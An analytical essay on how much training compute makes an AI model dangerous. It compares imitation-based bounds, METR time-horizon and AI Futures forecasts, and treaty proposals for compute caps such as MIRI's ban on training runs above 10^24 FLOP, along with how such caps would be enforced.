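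The larger problem is the distance of the extrapolation, which better fitting cannot remove. DeepMind's fit used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so none of those runs can have taken much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The median case lies 12 orders of magnitude beyond that. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and projected each to 300 times its largest run, which is only two and a half orders of magnitude. Curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard fit gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

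The model must also come within 0.0044 nats of perfect imitation to fool the judge, a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in E. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, and their value differs from DeepMind's by 0.12. If the loss of this kind of model levels off even 0.005 nats above the true unpredictability of human text, no amount of compute would let the model fool the judge for 21,000 tokens at the median slowdown. The bound would then be infinite and couldn't be used to estimate when models become dangerous.

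### Why danger does not require imitation

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but wanted more emphasis on the point that indistinguishability is sufficient, but not necessary, for human-level ability. Barnett and Besiroglu also make this point, with the example that a program can play superb Go in a style no one would mistake for a human's.

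We now have direct evidence that language models can match researchers at a task while remaining easy to tell apart from them. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) collected one-page plans for eight research projects, with one plan by a human researcher and three by mid-2025 models for each project. Four human reviewers, who did not know who had written each plan, recognised 79% of the AI plans, and the two main AI reviewers recognised all of them. Yet the human reviewers gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 3.51 out of 5 for AI and 3.52 for people. This was a small task, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

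Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested something closer to Epoch AI's benchmark. Their system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote whole papers, and the researchers submitted three of these to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold. The standard was low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the system's most promising outputs. Still, the largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the unadjusted median and five below the adjusted one. If models trained with that little compute can sometimes pass review, the bound is probably very loose.

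Imitating humans matters even less for causing harm than for doing science. Someone attacking a computer network does not care whether the code looks human. An attacker can also try many times and keep the attempt that works, whereas the Direct Approach requires a model to be convincing in a typical output.

The logic therefore runs in one direction only. If U is the compute at which a model becomes indistinguishable from an expert at a dangerous task, then danger-onset compute (C*) is at most U, and

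F(c) ≥ P(U ≤ c).

Like the biological anchors, this bound can show that a cap is too high but not that it is low enough.

### How good must the judge be?

Even the upper bound depends on a judge who notices incompetence. An ideal judge, with a slowdown of 1, would notice it, but the median case then rises to 10^46 FLOP. The median slowdown lowers this by 11 orders of magnitude by assuming a judge who uses about 2% of the available evidence and might therefore miss the errors that matter.

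Judges also vary widely in how well they detect AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to sort articles of under 1,000 words into human and AI writing. The four with little experience of AI writing tools did little better than chance, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 52% of the human ones. The five who often used the tools for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. These experts relied most on overused words and formulaic structure, which are weak evidence of whether the content is right.

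The opposite error is also possible. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice in replies to questions sent to newspapers. This result does not prove that the model could treat a patient. Similarly, someone who reads a model's scientific paper without repeating the experiment may not notice that the model invented the results.

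Sempere also had doubts about the constant slowdown. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and he suspected that people sometimes take evidence as pointing the wrong way rather than just underusing it. He pointed out that a model might be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally write something that clearly shows it is a model. Average loss per token doesn't show this pattern, which matters for a long task that one serious mistake can ruin.

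Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would replace one of the polled guesses with data. The experiment would not show whether the things people notice are signs of incompetence.

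### Replacing the paper with a dangerous task

The formula isn't specific to science, so an analyst worried about a narrower capability can replace the paper with whatever the dangerous task requires a model to write, such as a short piece of attack code or a set of technical instructions. The results below keep the slowdown at 53.1, use 2022 methods and leave out both adjustments.

| Length over which the model must fool the judge | FLOP, Epoch AI's constants | FLOP, refitted constants |
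|---|---|---|
| 21,000 tokens (Epoch AI's median) | 10^34.7 | 10^32.5 |
| 5,600 tokens (an average paper) | 10^31.0 | 10^29.2 |
| 2,000 tokens | 10^28.0 | 10^26.7 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10^26.1 | 10^25.0 |
| 500 tokens | 10^24.1 | 10^23.3 |

Shortening the task from 21,000 tokens to 1,000 lowers the compute requirement by seven to nine orders of magnitude. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2022, the requirement falls by roughly two more orders of magnitude. A 1,000-token task would then need at most about 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's proposed limit.

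That result may be too low, because the length of an output can be a poor measure of the work behind it. A short program that exploits a software flaw may follow days of searching for the flaw, and k should arguably include that search. Counting it could make a dangerous task longer than a scientific paper. The scaling law also describes average internet text, and specialist material may be harder to learn. Barnett suggests adding about two orders of magnitude for that, which would put the 1,000-token task at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP with current methods.

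One advantage of the shorter tasks over the original benchmark is that the formula's compute estimates for them fall within the range of existing models. The formula implies that a model trained with around 10^26 FLOP, even with 2022 methods, should match experts on tasks that take about 1,000 tokens in total. Evaluators can test this directly on dangerous tasks, without judging whether the output looks human.

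## The view that measured trends show danger is near

Comparisons with the brain and with a human author indicate only indirectly how capable a dangerous model would have to be. Many forecasters now start from what existing models can do, plotting a measured ability against compute or time and extending the line to a level they consider dangerous. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, bases its compute requirement on a benchmark trend. The group considers this better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

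This view relies on the trend in time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled professional would take over each of 228 software tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in the professional's time, at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

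### From a trend to a number of FLOP

To turn a trend into an estimate of danger-onset compute (C*), an analyst chooses a measure, decides what level of it is dangerous, fits the measure to effective compute and extends the fit to that level. Each choice adds uncertainty, which the analyst has to include in the FLOP estimate.

With time horizons the arithmetic is short. Let m be the base-10 logarithm of the horizon, and suppose m rises by b for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If a model trained with C₀ scores m₀, and danger starts at m_d, then

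log10 C* = log10 C₀ + (m_d − m₀) / b.

This assumes a straight line. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested that assumption on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

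We can estimate the slope, b, from growth rates. If each year training compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, which gives b ≈ 0.48. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the horizon was now doubling every four to four and a half months. A doubling time of four months gives b ≈ 0.84.

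Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that danger begins when a model can do a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours) of software work with 50% success. With the methods of early 2026, C* would be:

| Dangerous horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 10^27.4 | 10^28.4 |
| One working year | 10^28.7 | 10^30.6 |

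The starting compute and the danger levels are assumptions, but the spread is realistic. The slope matters more for the more distant target, because an error in the slope grows with every order of magnitude the line has to cover. If the errors are independent and small, the variance of log10 C* is roughly

(σ_d² + σ₀² + d²σ_b²) / b²,

where σ_d, σ₀ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the danger level, the starting score and the slope, and d is the distance of the extrapolation in orders of magnitude. Take the working year, a slope of 0.65 ± 0.15, a danger level uncertain by a factor of three and a starting horizon uncertain by a factor of 1.6. The distribution for C* then has a median of about 10^29.4 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, so its 5% quantile is about 3.5 × 10^27. That is a much narrower curve than Cotra's or Barnett's, but only because the formula takes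 the straight line for granted.

### How well compute predicts scores

Fitting horizon directly to compute would avoid relying on growth rates, but very little data exists for such a fit. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected records on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Most of the closed models, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate.

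The measure also changes. METR revised its task set in early 2026. Costa compared seven models tested on both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Other things being equal, this change would shorten an extrapolation of 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

Researchers have more data on ordinary benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They fitted the 98th percentile of scores rather than the average, which suits a cap because C* concerns what a competent developer could do. At 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, they estimate that models can reach 54% on hard competition mathematics, 42% on graduate-level science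 questions and 56% on MMLU-Pro.

They then fitted the curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models falling below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The tests covered only the range of compute used for the fit, so they show that the curve holds from one generation of models to the next, but not that it holds for larger training runs.

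In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the benchmark scores of leading models. They fitted each method to the earlier releases in a set of 38 models and tested it on the later ones. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of 12 percentage points. The most accurate method, with a typical error of 8 points, predicted a model's general ability score from its release date, then used that score to predict its benchmark score.

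It makes sense that the date does better, because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. But a cap would keep the largest permitted run the same size as time passed, so a trend fitted to dates would no longer apply. Forecasts for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, were also very uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match experts on a set of machine-learning research tasks around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

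The distance over which such forecasts hold is fairly short:

- *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast made when a large public training run was 4% complete. The run crashed at about 15%, and until then the predicted loss was off by 0.022 on average, against 0.058 for the project's own scaling law.
- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends indirect measures of ability to about four times the compute within one pretraining run. After pretraining, over nearly a doubling of compute, the average error was about 4% of the measure's range.
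- *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of pass rates, with relative errors of about 10%, when the largest model in the fit is within about two orders of magnitude of the target. Beyond that, the fitted parameters become unreliable.

OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding test across three orders of magnitude of training compute, although some individual problems did not become steadily easier as models grew. Only one of the four estimates in the table above, 10^27.4, is within two orders of magnitude of the starting model's compute.

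### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to extend a trend to a dangerous capability. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The danger is that such a system could speed up the research that produces its successors.

The original version converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need and decides whether each further doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. The model extends the trend to that horizon to estimate the effective compute required. It then simulates the growth of chips, staff and research output many times, with different parameter values, to estimate when a company will reach that level of compute.

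Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this way of setting the requirement had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about the shape of the curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the curve might rise to infinity at a finite amount of compute. Forecasters who expect this get a much lower requirement than those who extend a straight line.

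They therefore added two other anchors. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess over one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

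5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months,

so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is easier to connect to the milestone than a horizon of some number of years, but present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder 44 months away, and one of 4 puts it 13 months away.

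The revenue anchor relates a leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as a single scale built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which lets analysts compare models after individual tests become too easy. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecaster guesses what revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone, then extends the trend to that revenue. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers, so it is a looser guide to ability.

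All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people guessed the inputs and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### Why the forecasts moved in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised tasks and its results for new models both pointed to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

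The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to November 2027 and Lifland moved his to January 2030, mainly because of the new anchors. Kokotajlo also considered how events compared with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July.

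The model underestimated how much AI would be accelerating Anthropic's progress by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's estimate of that acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The median date was February 2027 in the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, while the team's simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team has not settled on an explanation for the model's error.

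For setting a cap, the method is more stable than these revisions make it look. A forecast date depends on both the compute required and how fast developers approach it. In April, Kokotajlo shortened the horizon requirement, which directly lowered the estimate of C*. The November revision was mostly about speed, so it is weaker evidence of how much compute is needed with today's methods, though it suggests that C* will fall sooner.

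### The requirement in physical FLOP

The uplift anchor can be converted into a compute requirement. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute rises about 81-fold in 21 months. If the leading model of August 2026 took 10^26 FLOP to train, an automated coder would need about 8 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of that month. Threefold efficiency gains each year then lower the physical figure:

| Date of the methods | FLOP for an automated coder |
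|---|---|
| August 2026 | 8 × 10^27 |
| May 2028 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| August 2030 | 10^26 |
| October 2034 | 10^24 |

If the leading model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, every figure would be five times higher. The rate of efficiency gains affects the figures for later dates but not the one for May 2028, because that figure is the size training runs would reach by then at fourfold growth a year.

The same conversion turns the published forecast dates into rough distributions for C*. The table uses the August forecasts and the methods of August 2026.

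| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3 × 10^26 (January 2027) | 2 × 10^27 (November 2027) |
| Halstead | 3 × 10^26 (January 2027) | 4 × 10^28 (January 2029) |
| Lifland | 8 × 10^26 (June 2027) | 5 × 10^29 (January 2030) |

The medians differ by a factor of more than 200, but the 10% quantiles are within a factor of three of each other. That agreement is useful for setting a cap, although the three estimates are not independent because they come from colleagues using the same model. The medians for later dates are less reliable, since growth will not stay at twelvefold a year for long if chip supply tightens or AI automates more of the research.

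The November forecasts imply that danger is even nearer. If training runs grow fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP, they will reach about 7 × 10^26 by the end of 2027. Someone who accepts that growth rate and expects a superhuman AI researcher by then must think that less than 10^27 FLOP will be enough to train one with the methods of 2027.

### Jumps

Abilities can arrive less evenly than a smooth curve suggests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

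No one could have fitted a useful trend to the March scores, because they were too close to zero to show a slope. The 30-point gap between the two setups also shows that estimates of C* can depend on the setup. The model and its training compute were the same in both, so an analyst who had seen only the standard result would have overestimated the compute needed for a perfect score.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability, is a milder case. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged it to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases about fourfold in seven months. Without a published compute figure, outsiders can't tell whether the model was more capable than the trend predicts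 for its compute or used more compute than expected.

Researchers have argued about such jumps for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones, so extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. As its success rate on each step rises from 63% to 96.5%, its score on the whole task rises from 1% to 70%. A measure that gave partial credit would show gradual improvement.

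Scoring does not explain every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites later work that traces some jumps to real breaks, which occur when a model's loss reaches a certain range. Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the danger can arrive suddenly. An attack on a computer network may need every step to work, in which case the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Their result does give evaluators a reason to measure the separate steps, where a trend may be visible before the whole attack succeeds.

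Allowing for jumps in ability widens an extrapolated distribution for C* mostly on the low side, because a jump upwards means that less compute is enough. For example, a trend might put C* at 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Adding a one-in-five chance that a break in the trend lowers C* a hundredfold only halves the median, but it reduces the 5% quantile by a factor of 12, from 2.3 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-in-five chance is invented, and past scores are little help in choosing a better number.

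Forecasters have struggled to estimate how likely such breaks in trend are. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures team considered nearly the same outcome likely.

### Which score is dangerous?

The usual objection to this view is that nobody knows what score makes a model dangerous, so the trend line has no proper end point. This is true of benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where no particular percentage corresponds to a harm. The objection is weaker for measures closer to the harm itself. An uplift of 20, for example, means that a company's research has changed, whatever its models score on tests.

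If an analyst has only a range of plausible danger levels, F(c) becomes the probability that a run of size c reaches a level drawn from that range. In the time-horizon example, moving the danger level from a working month to a working year changes C* by 1.3 or 2.3 orders of magnitude, depending on the slope. That is a large change for a negotiator to deal with, but it is far smaller than the 13 orders of magnitude that one polled input contributed to the Direct Approach.

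A harder problem is that a benchmark score may overstate what a model can do outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If danger requires competence at that kind of messy work, correcting a 33-fold error in the horizon raises the estimate of C* by roughly two to three orders of magnitude. The correction should be smaller for tasks more like those in the benchmark, where the model can check whether an attempt has worked, as it often can when breaking into a computer.

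An evaluator can also judge that today's model is safe and ask how much further the trend could go before that judgement stops holding, which avoids having to name the score at which a model becomes dangerous. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the time-horizon trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it had examined, though it could not rule out a break in the trend.

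At the growth rates used here, effective compute increases about 3.5-fold in six months. If a treaty capped training compute at the tested model's level and methods kept improving threefold a year, that margin would last a little under 14 months.

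## The view that nobody knows, so caution must set the number

METR's method gives a margin of some months around a model that METR has already tested. A treaty needs a limit that will hold for years and cover models nobody has trained yet. MIRI's technical governance team thinks that no existing method can supply such a limit, and that negotiators should therefore pick a number low enough to be safe even though they don't know where the danger begins.

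*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs about a million dollars. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need prior approval and could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors would monitor the runs. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

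The two lower numbers have practical reasons behind them. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, so hobbyists won't exceed that limit by accident. Models of that size have also looked harmless so far. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Nobody can stop people from running the downloaded copies, but inspectors might be able to stop large-scale retraining.

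The team is worried about superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The team also wants to stop short of AI that could automate AI research. Danger-onset compute (C*) here is therefore the compute needed for a far more demanding capability than helping someone make a weapon.

### The case for a low cap

MIRI starts from the claim that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so someone still has to connect the loss to a real ability and show that the ability is dangerous. The record so far supports MIRI, since both the Direct Approach and the trend forecasts relied on guesses for that step.

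Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Both are improving quickly, so a curve fitted today is a poor guide to what the field will produce in two years. MIRI thinks its treaty could change this. If a halt really froze algorithms and data, researchers might be able to make solid predictions, and negotiators could then revise the cap on better evidence.

Current models may already be close to danger. In 2025 MIRI pointed out that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures team calculated a 1.7-fold speedup for Anthropic, which suggests that this part of the case has become stronger since then.

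A cap will also be less strict by the time a treaty takes effect than when negotiators wrote it, because training methods will improve during the one to two years MIRI expects that to take. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will by then achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods.

MIRI concludes from this that the world should brake, like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for better evidence, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty has to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and that takes much more intrusive inspection. During the wait, chips also spread, and governments may start building secret data centres.

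The best argument for setting a cap without a distribution is that a cap set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Negotiators can raise a low cap, but they may be unable to contain a model that someone has already trained under a high one. Raising a low cap is harder than this argument suggests, though, because under the draft either the United States or China could block an increase.

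MIRI openly calls its 10^24 FLOP cap a gamble and does not claim that it is safe. It is also gambling that illicit, secret research will never make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a dangerous AI, since runs below that size would go unmonitored. If 10^24 is only just safe when the treaty starts, training would have to become a hundred times more efficient before an unmonitored run could be dangerous. If efficiency tripled each year, the usual rate, that would take a little over four years.

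### The other proposed numbers

MIRI's ban, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, is at the low end of the recent proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four of them, and the highest bans start a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The higher figures come from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024). An earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), also started at 10^24 FLOP.

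| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from | Basis for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | About the size of ChatGPT; most AI work needs far less |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Slightly below near-frontier models of 2025, with room for better methods |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | A figure that regulatory proposals often cite |
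| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Larger than any model trained at the time |
| Miotti, Bilge and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Part of a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years |

None of these reasons is a probability distribution over C*. Most of them place the limit by reference to models that already existed.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of the 2023 figure. Miotti argued that AI systems already used about as much computing power as a human brain, that GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that leading developers expected human-level AI within a few years. The comparison with the brain relies on Moravec's estimates, which left out training. The other two points were good reasons to worry in 2023, but they would support a limit of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP just as well.

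Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow their starting figure but propose a way to update it. Evaluators would run a broad set of capability tests, and regulators would adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. Because the tests are imprecise, regulators would also keep a substantial safety margin. This procedure could track how fast C* is falling, but it can't show whether the first limit was near the right level.

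Aguirre's number is higher partly because he wants the cap only to prevent runaway superintelligence. He concedes that only a "quite low" cap would be likely to stop human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he would deal with such AI through liability law and licensing. He also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a finished model can run.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the largest known training run, so it would not yet stop anyone. It may also be too high for its purpose, since the AI Futures team's November forecasts imply that a superhuman AI researcher will take less compute than that.

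Andrea Miotti helped write both the lowest and the highest of these bans. The limit rose a thousandfold between the two plans, although better methods should have lowered it. His estimate of C* probably did not rise that much. The limit more likely rose because frontier training runs had grown, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP would by then have covered many commercial models.

Some proposals set limits that depend on who does the training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to exceed 10^23 FLOP, and would cap that laboratory at 2.5 × 10^25. Another proposal in the review would ban "unacceptable" risk without naming a number, so inspectors would have nothing to measure.

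### Can caution choose a number?

Aguirre also appeals to precaution because people find it very hard to withdraw a system once it is in use, which is much the same reason Scher and colleagues give. Yet his cap is a thousand times higher than theirs. Precaution is a reason for negotiators to leave a margin, but they need some other way to decide how large it should be.

Guarding against the worst case doesn't determine the cap either. One reader of MIRI's post thought superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 27 hours. Ruling out every such possibility would mean banning a great deal of ordinary machine learning. MIRI allows runs ten thousand times larger, so it must consider this possibility unlikely enough to accept. Scher and colleagues nearly say this when they explain that they chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it is below the level at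 which they expect current methods to produce dangerous AI, which is a judgement about probability.

The choice between two caps shows what is at stake in such judgements. Let B be the value of the models that a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits and a cap of 10^22 forbids, and let D be the cost of a catastrophe. Assume that someone will use the full allowance and that a large enough run leads to the catastrophe. A negotiator who weighs costs against benefits and prefers 10^24 must then believe that

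F(10^24) − F(10^22) < B / D.

A negotiator who prefers 10^22 either thinks the extra probability is larger or values B and D differently. If neither negotiator states probabilities, they can't tell which of these they disagree about, and no experiment could settle the argument.

MIRI could reply that an invented distribution would only make guesses look like measurements. That is a fair objection to a precise curve, but a rough range would mostly avoid the problem. Someone who says the chance is "between one in a thousand and one in twenty" admits a great deal of ignorance but still gives the other side something to dispute.

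Another way to set a cap without a distribution is to rely on experience. People have used models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP without losing control of the world, and rival governments can agree on that even if their forecasts differ. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they say that the performance of existing models indicates how much compute appears safe.

Experience alone would support a much higher cap. MIRI considered the frontier models of 2025 not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and the largest known training run was about 500 times MIRI's limit. Progress before the treaty takes effect accounts for a factor of three to nine of that gap. The remaining factor of roughly 50 to 170 is a margin for other risks, such as an unusually skilled developer or a sudden breakthrough. Judging whether that margin is too large or too small still requires estimating how likely those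 risks are.

### Models already above the limit

The proposed cap is lower than the compute used to train models that many people already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI replies that people could keep using these models, and that the margin is meant to allow for later progress. Arms-control treaties have required more than this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

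The objection is also weaker than it looks from the raw numbers, because after one to two years of progress at the usual rate, developers could train a model about as good as either of these two without exceeding the cap. The treaty would prevent only improvement beyond roughly that level.

Leaving old models in use creates a different problem, because a developer could download the best available model and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The danger then depends on what that model could become, which a limit on training from scratch does little to control. Every year without a treaty adds stronger models to those the treaty would leave in use. MIRI's argument depends on the halt coming before anyone trains a dangerous model, so a long delay would undermine the proposal even if negotiators lowered the cap to keep up with better methods.

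Another reader warned MIRI that politicians may find its cap extreme, because the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political reasons. MIRI replied that its post had focused on safety.

The comparison is a little misleading, since the legal thresholds do not ban anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds only as a filter for closer scrutiny. Someone who trusted that scrutiny would set a ban well above the legal thresholds, but MIRI sets it below them because it thinks scrutiny of a finished model may come too late.

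### Enforcing a low limit

The reader who raised the possibility of superintelligence at 10^20 FLOP concluded that nobody could enforce a cap that low, so negotiators should plan around what they can enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly enforcement gets harder as facilities shrink. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it. The cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip data centre looks like that of a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

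MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, larger hidden facilities would take this long:

| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years |

Inspectors could enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP by finding only the largest sites, but a cap of 10^24 would require them to find almost every site. MIRI acknowledges that a higher threshold would be easier to monitor but gives this little weight. Its draft instead requires governments to register and monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

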